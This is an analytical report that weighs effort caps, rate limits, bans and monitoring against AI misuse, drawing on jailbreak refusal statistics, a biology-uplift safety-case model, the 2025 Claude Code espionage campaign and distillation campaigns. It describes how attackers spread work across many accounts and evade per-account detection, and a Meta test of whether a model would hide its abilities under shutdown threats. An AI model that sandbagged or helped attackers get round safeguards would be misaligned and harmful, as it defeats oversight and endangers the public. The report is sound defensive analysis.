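A user who can't choose high effort can try more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an effort cap halves an attacker's success rate from 40 to 20 per cent, the attacker has a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 49 per cent chance in three. Two or three capped attempts therefore do about as well as one uncapped attempt. If an uncapped attempt uses three times as many tokens as a capped one, the cap may not raise the attacker's costs.

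The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Hackers often can, but someone asking for laboratory advice may have to run an experiment to find out whether an answer is right.

A user who can't check the answers could ask several times and take the most common one. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, the majority of five answers is right 68 per cent of the time. If it is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 32 per cent of the time, which is worse than asking once. A user who could check each answer would find a correct one among the five 92 per cent of the time, even with the weaker model.

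Long procedures make this problem worse because small differences in accuracy compound. If a project depended on ten answers as reliable as those on ProtocolQA, and errors were independent, Muse Spark would get all ten right 26 per cent of the time, or 52 per cent with Contemplating. Real procedures don't resemble ten multiple-choice questions, and people can notice and correct mistakes, but the example shows how a 6-point gain on a test could matter more in practice than it seems to.

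Follow-up questions help in a different way, by letting the user break a problem into parts and carry each result forward. This fails when the user can't tell which parts matter or the model lacks the knowledge altogether. It also fails when no single attempt at the lower setting has any chance of success, since repeating the attempt won't help.

More requests also give the provider more chances to detect misuse. If its monitors flagged 5 per cent of harmful requests, they would catch at least one in a set of twenty about 64 per cent of the time. OpenAI expects that someone seeking a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and it relies on refusals, blocks and bans to interrupt them. An effort cap might therefore work better with monitoring than alone, by forcing an attacker to send more requests, though the benefit would be small if the extra requests looked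 harmless.

### The effect on refusals

Models also use their reasoning to decide whether to help. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to apply its safety policies as they reason, and says this makes them better at resisting jailbreaks. An effort cap could therefore weaken this safeguard as well as the model's abilities.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 are consistent with this. OpenAI added known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's refusals) to harmful requests and measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer. The table compares its reasoning models with faster models from the same two generations. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, dates from 2024.

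| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking (reasoning, %) | gpt-5-main (fast, %) | o3 (reasoning, %) | GPT-4o (fast, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5 | 6.6 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Violence | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Sexual content | 0.5 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 |

The reasoning models did better in every category. But they are different models from the fast ones and were trained differently, so the gap doesn't show how a single model would perform if OpenAI reduced its reasoning time.

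To find out whether Contemplating would hide its abilities, Meta ran its biology tests with added threats to discontinue the model. The refusal rate rose from 2.1 to 55.9 per cent on the human pathogens test and from 0.5 to 30.1 per cent on virology. In its written reasoning, the model treated the threats as jailbreak attempts and refused for that reason. With less reasoning, the model might have missed the warning signs, but Meta did not test this.

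Meta's other results don't show that more reasoning reliably improves refusals. Meta sent 600 requests for help with cyberattacks to three modes of Meta AI. Instant mode, which its name suggests reasons least, complied with 0.2 per cent of them, Thinking with 2.2 per cent and Contemplating with 1.3 per cent. When Meta added 22 known jailbreaks, at least one worked on 8.2 per cent of the requests in Thinking mode and 7.2 per cent in Contemplating. The uncertainty on each of these two figures is about 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Contemplating resisted some kinds of attack better than Thinking and others worse.

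Muse Spark refused 98.0 per cent of the 501 dangerous biology requests in BioTIER, while Contemplating refused 95.4 per cent, or about 13 fewer requests. The mode may not be the cause of the difference, because Meta tested Contemplating with all of Meta AI's safeguards on, and some of its Muse Spark figures are for the model alone.

Training seems to matter more than reasoning length. In September 2026, OpenAI tested several models on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model, refused 5.8 per cent of the high-risk biology prompts, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3 per cent. The test was unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol because the jailbreaks had been written to defeat OpenAI's earlier models. Even so, its reasoning did little to protect it, and OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to new safety training.

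Safeguards outside the model can make an even larger difference. Meta reports that in a test where models had to deceive a simulated victim over several messages, Muse Spark alone complied with 68.8 per cent of requests. With Meta AI's other safeguards added, the rate fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 per cent, and in Contemplating mode it was zero. If an effort cap made the model slightly worse at refusing, these safeguards would probably still catch most of the extra failures. The risk is greater in products that rely mainly on the model's refusals, and Meta suggests that business API services may have looser filters than public chat apps.

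## A novice seeking help with a biological weapon: a quantitative model

Whether a delay would make an attacker give up depends on how patient the attacker is and how much of the project consists of waiting for answers, so it can't be determined from tests of a model's abilities. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) includes both factors in a formula. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The one in this paper concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper doesn't specify the type of harm, but some of its examples involve biological weapons.

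The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only efforts that last more than two weeks as misuse attempts. Its "uplift model" estimates how much extra harm novices would cause because the assistant exists. AISI, which co-wrote the paper, presents the uplift model in its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, as the link between safeguard tests and decisions about releasing an AI model.

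### Inputs and equations

Experts on the threat supply most of the inputs. The two inputs that describe the unprotected assistant also draw on tests of its abilities. The developer measures the time lost to safeguards by paying a red team to get harmful requests answered and recording how long it takes.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt |
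| f(t) | Distribution of the time attackers will invest before they stop |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unprotected assistant |
| Q | Harmful requests per day the attacker makes when nothing gets in the way |
| E(r) | Total time lost to safeguards in getting r requests answered |

The annual risk in any scenario is:

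risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral multiplies the probability of each length of time an attacker might invest by the chance of success in that time, and adds up the results. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

The printed equation for the second of these risks uses p_pre, the success curve for the unprotected assistant, as its baseline, which appears to be a mistake. Safeguards only add time in this model, so uplift over that baseline could never be positive, however dangerous the assistant was. The baseline should be p_none, which the paper defines but never uses in its equations.

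Safeguards enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_post is the success curve for the protected assistant. Without safeguards, an attacker who makes 10 requests a day reaches the hundredth on day 10. If safeguards add 15 days of delay, the attacker reaches the hundredth request on day 25, with the same chance of success. Risk falls because some people give up during the delay.

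### Adding a rate limit

The safeguards in the paper are refusal training, filters on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and rapid fixes for discovered jailbreaks. They don't include rate limits. The closest measure is a suggestion that testers submit an answer for grading at most once every five minutes, so that they can't keep guessing.

A rate limit fits easily into the model, though, because the model already measures safeguards in time. The extension below is an illustration with invented numbers, and none of it comes from Clymer and colleagues. If each account may receive c answers a day and the attacker has n accounts, then:

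days to get r answers = r / (the smaller of Q and n × c) + E(r)

Suppose a project requires 200 answers, the attacker wants 10 a day, and the other safeguards cause no delay. Without a limit, getting the answers takes 20 days. A cap of 20 answers a day doesn't change this, but a cap of 3 increases it to 67 days.

To estimate how the delay affects risk, suppose an attacker has no chance of success before getting all 200 answers and a fixed chance afterwards. The risk is then proportional to the share of attackers who persist long enough to get them all. If persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, the share who persist for at least t days is e^(−t/30).

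| Cap per account | Accounts | Answers per day | Days for 200 answers | Attackers who last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 a day | 1 | 10 | 20 | 51% |
| 3 a day | 1 | 3 | 67 | 11% |
| 3 a day | 2 | 6 | 33 | 33% |
| 3 a day | 3 | 9 | 22 | 48% |
| 3 a day | 5 | 10 | 20 | 51% |

If the attacker has one account, the cap of 3 prevents 79 per cent of the successes. A second account restores more than half of those successes, and with five the cap has no effect. Commercial distillation networks have thousands of accounts, far more than the five needed here.

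About 37 per cent of people in this distribution give up within two weeks, so Clymer and colleagues wouldn't count them as making an attempt. Once they are excluded, the share who last rises to 82 per cent without the cap and 17 per cent with it, but the cap still prevents 79 per cent of successes.

Unlike most other safeguards, a rate limit keeps working after someone finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets any harmful request answered. Clymer and colleagues simulated this kind of sudden failure. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the developer's threshold, so a developer who could fix the problem or restrict access within a month would be in time. In the illustration, someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would have all 200 answers after 20 days, but with one account and a cap of 3 a day, they would have only 90 by the end of the month.

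### How many answers a novice can use

The result depends heavily on the 10 answers a day. Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice wants a fixed number of answers each day and gains little from any more. In their example, experts put that number at no more than 3, because the novice spends the rest of the day on other parts of the project. Clymer and colleagues use this number to decide how often the developer should fix jailbreaks during testing. No measurement supports the number, which is a placeholder for a judgement that a real developer would have to obtain.

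If 3 is right, the project takes 67 days even without a cap, so a cap of 3 has no effect. To slow the project, the provider would have to allow only one or two answers a day. A cap of 1 would stretch it to 200 days and reduce the share of novices who last to the end from 11 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but would also make a general-purpose assistant nearly useless. For comparison, Anthropic's lowest paid tier in May 2026 allowed 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day.

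*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) provides some evidence on how many prompts novices send. It describes an eight-week trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of tasks relevant to biological misuse. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, in four-hour sessions. Over the trial's 39 sessions, that is about 900 prompts, which would take about ten months to send at 3 a day.

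This doesn't necessarily contradict the figure of 3, because not every prompt gets a useful answer. Some prompts are follow-ups or corrections, and others get wrong answers. If a participant needed about eight prompts per useful answer, 23 prompts would yield about 3 useful answers. However, a provider can count only the prompts, and at that rate a cap of 3 prompts a day would allow roughly one useful answer every two or three days.

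The trial gives weak support to the idea that extra answers add little. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at the one task where enough people succeeded for Hong and colleagues to check. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large benefit, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which could hide a benefit. If heavier use doesn't help, rate limits would barely hinder an attacker, because the answers they remove would add little.

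Limits set for heavy automated use would not affect a novice like this. The heaviest user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than 5 per cent of the smallest token budget with which any model completed AISI's simulated network attack. A tighter limit would also fail to separate attackers from ordinary users. Most participants were undergraduates, and a student using a chatbot to get through a practical course might easily ask as many questions as they did.

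### Bans and identity checks

In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical example, the developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, and finally bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for the user to come back.

The developer measures the effect in two stages. During the main test, it doesn't actually ban the red team, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, it tells them when they would have lost the account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. A second red team sets the size of the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't try. The total time lost is therefore:

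E(r) = time spent getting past refusals and filters + number of bans × time to replace an account

In the illustration, suppose that each account is banned after 20 harmful answers. The attacker then needs ten accounts to get 200 answers and has to replace a banned account nine times. If each replacement takes an hour, the bans add nine hours to the project, and about 51 per cent of attackers last. If identity checks raise the replacement time to five days, the bans add 45 days. The project then takes 65 days, and 11 per cent last, the same as with a cap of 3 answers a day. Ordinary users would have to pass the identity check once but could then ask as many questions as they liked.

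Identity checks also make a rate limit harder to get around. Suppose there are no bans, each account is capped at 3 answers a day, and every extra account takes five days to set up before the work can start. The attacker's fastest option is to use three accounts, which takes 32 days. 34 per cent of attackers persist long enough to finish, compared with 51 per cent without identity checks.

Treating a ban purely as lost time probably understates its value. A report to the police could end the attempt, and a person banned under their own identity has no second one to use. But some attackers never have to pass an identity check. In a hacking case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an attacker used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks. That would be just long enough to get all 200 answers at 10 a day, but would yield only 63 at 3 a day.

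The larger difficulty is deciding whom to ban. Much of the knowledge involved has ordinary scientific uses. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic has found sophisticated actors rely on this to maintain "plausible deniability" about their research. An account that looks legitimate may get far more than 20 answers before it is banned, in which case bans cause almost no delay.

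*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that filtering requests is the wrong approach for specialised biological AI tools. It proposes monitoring users and verifying their identities in three tiers, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering checks. In the first tier, research institutions vouch for users. This would be less of a burden than checking the identity of every chatbot user, since most people who need such tools already belong to institutions. However, it would mainly keep out novices. The five biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 all involved scientists (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*), and some of them might well have had an institution to vouch for them.

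### Uncertain inputs

Clymer and colleagues call their formula a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but consider it more helpful than no model. That is fair as long as nobody treats its output as a measurement. The table shows how much one input can matter. It keeps the 200 answers and the cap of 3, assumes a single account, and changes only the average time that attackers persist.

| Average persistence | Last 20 days (no cap) | Last 67 days (cap of 3) | Successes prevented |
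|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 14% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 30 days | 51% | 11% | 79% |
| 90 days | 80% | 48% | 40% |
| 180 days | 89% | 69% | 23% |

The cap stops nearly all the people who lose interest quickly, but they were unlikely to succeed even without it. It is much less effective against patient people, who account for most of the risk.

There is little data for choosing a row. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity experts can consult decades of records of real attacks, while experts in biology mostly have to reason about attacks that have never happened. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks each expert for a confidence interval as well as a best guess, and uses a structured procedure to reduce overconfidence. The intervals at least show how uncertain the estimates are, and a developer could run the whole range through the model.

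Experts can also be wrong in the same direction. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' trial. They included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would complete the three main tasks with the internet alone and 27 per cent with AI. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. Virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 per cent.

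Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a very large human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate, in 2028. The median forecast was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Even the illustration's 79 per cent reduction, roughly fivefold, is small compared with that disagreement.

The same survey suggests that novices' laboratory skill is only part of the overall risk. When forecasters were asked to imagine that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at the tasks, their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, making success five times as likely at every point in time would multiply the risk by five. The two results are compatible if much of the outbreak risk comes from accidents and skilled people, which the formula leaves out.

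An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, did ask about safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a dangerous virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4 per cent with a package of closed models, protection against jailbreaks, and screening of customers and orders by companies that sell synthetic genetic material. Experts thus expected the package to remove about nine tenths of the increase without any rate limit, although their answers don't show how much each measure contributed.

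The success curves are also uncertain, and they are changing. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the group with AI completed the main tasks no more often than the group without it. If p_pre and p_none are the same, the uplift is zero and no safeguard can reduce it. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also succeeded at one task about six days sooner, which matters because an assistant raises risk only by saving time in Clymer and colleagues' model.

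*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalyses the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task, and suggests that newer models would help more. Of the 60 participants who requested materials, 31 then worked from a plan that could not have succeeded, often after bad advice from the AI. Of the other 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly written questions better.

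Novices already gain more from AI on computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Hands-on work may not be a dependable obstacle either. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, p_none and the part of the risk that a limit on AI use can't affect are both higher than many people assume.

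Better AI models would also weaken a fixed cap. If clearer answers cut the number of questions required from 200 to 100, an attacker limited to 3 a day would finish in 33 days instead of 67, and the share of attackers who persist long enough to finish would rise from 11 to 33 per cent. Attackers might get a similar effect by asking the assistant only the hardest questions and looking up the rest elsewhere. The quantitative model excludes this possibility because its attackers ask the same questions in the same order whatever the safeguards.

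The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts each year. A capable assistant might lead more people to try, which would raise the risk even if each attempt took as long as before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately estimates how AI changes the efficacy, volume and targets of cyberattacks.

### Few requests and larger budgets

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when a small number of requests can cause serious harm. An attacker who needed 5 answers instead of 200 would finish on the second day under a cap of 3 a day. The share of attackers who persisted long enough to finish would fall only from 98 to 95 per cent.

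Bans also work poorly against low-volume misuse. If the provider's monitors had an independent 1 per cent chance of flagging each harmful request, they would have an 87 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 200 requests, but only a 5 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 5. A developer that takes a month to fix a jailbreak would be far too late. The provider has to stop individual requests through refusals or filters, because the attacker sends too few for anything else to take effect.

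The novice's $30,000 budget restricts their other spending more than the number of answers they can buy. If each of the 200 answers used 5,000 output tokens, they would cost $40 in total at Claude Fable 5.2's price, plus a little for input. A richer attacker can pay for more accounts, and for staff who keep working after a lone person would have given up. Skilled staff would also need fewer answers. If the group needed 100 answers and persisted for 180 days on average, the cap of 3 would prevent only 12 per cent of successes, even with just one account.

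The safety case excludes such attackers by assumption. One of its main claims is that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices, and the developer has to support that claim with expert judgement. If the assistant also helped trained scientists, the claim would be false, and a low estimate from the uplift model would cover only part of the risk.

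## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic caught hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Such a group has money, staff and patience that a lone novice lacks. The paper gives enough figures to roughly compare a real attack's use of a model with the limits that providers set, although some of the most useful figures are missing.

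| Measure | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Organisations targeted | About 30 |
| Successful intrusions | "A handful" |
| Share of tactical work done by Claude | 80–90% |
| Peak request rate | Thousands of requests, often several a second |
| First confirmed attack to detection | Within two weeks |
| Period of account bans after detection | Ten days |
| Number of accounts | "Many" |
| Total requests and tokens | Not published |

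The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A press report archived in the AI Incident Database says as many as four intrusions succeeded, which would be about 13 per cent of the targets.

People chose the targets and approved the important steps, perhaps four to six times in each hacking campaign. Anthropic says that in one stage of an attack, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. At those ratios, one person could oversee about 20 such jobs at once. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave a more cautious estimate in December 2025, when he told Congress that one operator with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum,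 AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

### Would a standard limit have stopped it?

Anthropic's first public summary gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The difference between these rates greatly affects whether a rate limit would have mattered.

Ansari's figures for May 2026 range from 50 requests a minute on the lowest paid tier to 4,000 on the top standard one. They allow only a rough comparison, because Anthropic's limits may have been different in September 2025. At 2,000 requests a second, the attackers would have needed 30 top-tier accounts running at full capacity, or 2,400 on the lowest tier. At three a second, four accounts on the lowest tier would have been enough, and a single top-tier account could have handled 22 times that rate.

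A limit on the lowest tier would have slowed an attacker with one account, but not by much. If the peak consisted of 5,000 requests at three a second, it lasted 28 minutes, and one account limited to 50 requests a minute would have taken 100 minutes. Since the group had many accounts, it probably would have avoided even that delay.

The peak rate also resembles legitimate use. A programming agent sends a request at every step, so if each step takes ten seconds, a company with 30 developers each running one agent would send three requests a second. Anthropic points out that human hackers could not match this speed, which is good evidence that the attackers had automated their work, but most heavy users of Claude Code have done the same.

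Total use is harder to compare, because Anthropic hasn't published it. Suppose, for a rough estimate, that the attackers used 100 million tokens on each of the 30 targets, as much as AISI allowed per attempt in its longest hacking tests. Those 3 billion tokens would cost about $2,550 at the price AISI gives for somewhat later Claude models. Six accounts at today's lowest monthly spending cap of $500 would be enough to cover that. Even ten times that many tokens would cost about an eighth of what one account on the highest standard tier may now spend in a month.

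Three billion tokens spread over ten nine-hour working days is about 556,000 a minute. Under the old lowest limit of 30,000 input tokens a minute, this would have taken 19 accounts if none of the input came from the cache. If caching was as heavy as in the *AgentDecarbonizer* study, one account would have been nearly enough. The number needed would probably have been in between. Anthropic says Claude read far more data than it wrote because it was analysing stolen information, and newly stolen files can't be in the cache the first time the model reads them.

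A standard limit therefore would not have stopped the campaign, and would have slowed it only if the group had been short of accounts. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the accounts reached a limit, or whether the attackers used the API or subscriptions, whose five-hour and weekly allowances might have hindered them more.

### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic's report says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Graham testified that one of Anthropic's automated systems for detecting suspicious activity prompted an immediate human investigation. These systems include classifiers trained to recognise cyberattacks and rules that match known patterns. Neither account mentions a user hitting a rate limit, so the activity seems to have stood out because of what it contained and how long it continued.

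Usage data was more clearly useful once the investigation had begun. Anthropic used request volumes, speed and activity patterns to estimate how much of the work Claude had done. The timing of the requests also helped identify the group. Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

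At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken about two weeks. Graham replied that the group had gone to great lengths to hide, and that the separate pieces of its work looked harmless until investigators put them together. This is a problem for any safeguard applied to one account at a time, including a rate limit.

A rate limit still gives the provider extra time, but how much that reduces the damage depends on what triggers detection:

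work done before shutdown = work done before detection + (rate of work × response time)

Suppose the attackers worked at a steady pace for 14 days before detection and another ten while Anthropic found and closed their accounts, completing 24 days' work in total. If a limit had halved their pace, and the provider needed to see a certain amount of suspicious activity before it noticed, detection would have taken 28 days, and the attackers would have done the same amount of work by then. They would have completed only five days' worth during the response, for a total of 19, or 21 per cent less. If detection took 14 days regardless of volume, the same limit would have halved the total.

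If the attackers had worked at a steady pace, closing every account on the day of detection would have prevented the following ten days' work, or 42 per cent of the total. The actual reduction would have been smaller, because Anthropic closed accounts as it found them and the attackers presumably got less done as the ten days went on. Still, a provider in this position would probably prevent more misuse by finding linked accounts quickly than by halving everyone's rate limit.

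### Limits and warning signals

A provider can also use volume as a warning signal, without blocking anyone. A limit low enough to constrain an attacker also restricts every legitimate customer with the same usage. A warning threshold can be much lower, because the provider only reviews the activity of customers who cross it more closely. The provider can also keep the threshold secret, whereas customers need to know their limits to plan around them.

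The drawback is that most heavy users are innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a provider has a million accounts and attackers control 100 of them. A volume threshold flags half of the attackers' accounts and 1 per cent of the others. Investigators would then have about 10,000 innocent accounts and 50 malicious ones to review, or about one malicious account in every 200. Now suppose they review only the accounts that a cyberattack classifier also flags. If the classifier flags 80 per cent of malicious accounts and 1 per cent of innocent ones, independently of volume, about 100 innocent accounts and 40 malicious ones remain, which a team could realistically review.

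Anthropic's later research also suggests that volume alone is a weak signal. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the possible harm, and concluded that the most dangerous users "are not always the loudest or the most prolific".

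The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 of the hacking techniques in a standard catalogue, compared with 16 for the median account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27. Misuse of Claude Code didn't distinguish the dangerous users either, since 80 per cent of the accounts had misused it. This is indirect evidence about volume, because Guru and colleagues counted types of activity, not requests or tokens. They also selected accounts that Anthropic knew a lot about, which may not be typical.

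Anthropic's response to the campaign fits these findings. It improved its classifiers, began developing early-warning systems for autonomous attacks and worked on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. By June 2026, it was also blocking some prohibited activity on its most capable models as each request arrived. It does not list lower rate limits among these changes.

### Outside criticism

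Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) says that some called it "made up" and others thought Anthropic had overstated the incident. The most common complaint was that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that attackers leave in a system. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without them, other possible victims cannot check whether the same group attacked them.

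Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. This helps those partners, but independent researchers cannot check the account. Anthropic is still the only source for the figures on Claude's share of the work and the number of intrusions.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that nobody outside Anthropic knows which tasks AI sped up and which ordinary hacking tools could have done. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, similarly described the techniques as "off-the-shelf". If they are right, the attackers could have replaced some of their requests to Claude with conventional software, and a strict usage limit would have hindered them less than one would expect from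 the 80–90 per cent figure. Klein acknowledged that people built the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part of the operation.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could have used a private one. She suspects they wanted to be seen. There is no direct evidence for this, but if it is true, Anthropic would probably need more than the two weeks it took here to detect a group that tried harder to stay hidden. Attackers who run a model on their own hardware avoid a provider's monitoring.

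### Later campaigns

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report says the way of working the company saw in 2025 has spread to every kind of attacker it investigates. The table compares the original campaign with four later ones. The success counts for the four later campaigns are minimums, and the targets differed so much that the success rates aren't directly comparable.

| Operation | Organisations targeted | Successes | Published duration |
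|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | About 30 | Up to 4 | Detected within two weeks |
| Chinese-speaking group | About 50 | 3 | – |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 | 8 | – |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 | 14 | A month |
| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 | – | About four days |

The number of targets has changed less than the number of people needed to attack them. The activist, working alone with stolen access, broke into a third of the targets. Those targets, which were political parties, media organisations and the companies that serve them, may have had weaker defences than the governments and large firms attacked in 2025.

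Anthropic gives no token or request totals for any of these operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives only a rough figure for a similar case, reporting that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test attacks on them. That volume would fit easily within standard limits, but the repetition is more distinctive. Google also reports that attackers pool accounts, and suggests that providers look for signs of pooling in network data, which could reveal a group whose individual accounts all look normal.

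Some usage signals, such as time of activity, are becoming less reliable. The group behind the 2025 campaign worked during office hours, but the Chinese-speaking group in the 2026 report had agents that kept working while their owners were away, including 13 that collected information on a schedule. Many businesses also run agents this way.

The time available to respond has also shrunk. In one 2026 case, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they extracted login data covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Detection within two weeks, followed by ten days of account bans, would be far too slow for either attack. The provider would have to act on a warning within hours and, for the fastest attacks, block the harmful requests themselves.

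## The distillation campaigns and their thousands of accounts

Anthropic did not say how many accounts the espionage group used, but it has published the number of accounts used for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic says several Chinese companies have distilled Claude in breach of its terms of service and its ban on commercial access from China. Distillers usually need a large number of answers, so limits on individual accounts should hinder distillation if they hinder any kind of misuse.

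### Accounts and exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports on a June letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), and had raised its figures for Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

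| Accused companies | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (February) | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 | Not published |
| Alibaba (June) | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 | 45 days |
| Alibaba (September) | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million | Up to 860 a day at the peak | May to July |

The two Alibaba campaigns overlap in time, so their totals shouldn't be added together. The February average also covers campaigns that differed widely. MiniMax made over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek only about 150,000. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so it averaged at least 3,400 exchanges per account.

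Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a much smaller campaign against Gemini in February, with over 100,000 prompts, but didn't give the number of accounts or the duration. The US government's figures are vaguer. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since late 2024. A White House memo from April, which Lawfare quotes, refers to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

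### The replies

None of the three companies had replied to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and TechRadar quotes it as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies the advisory named responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

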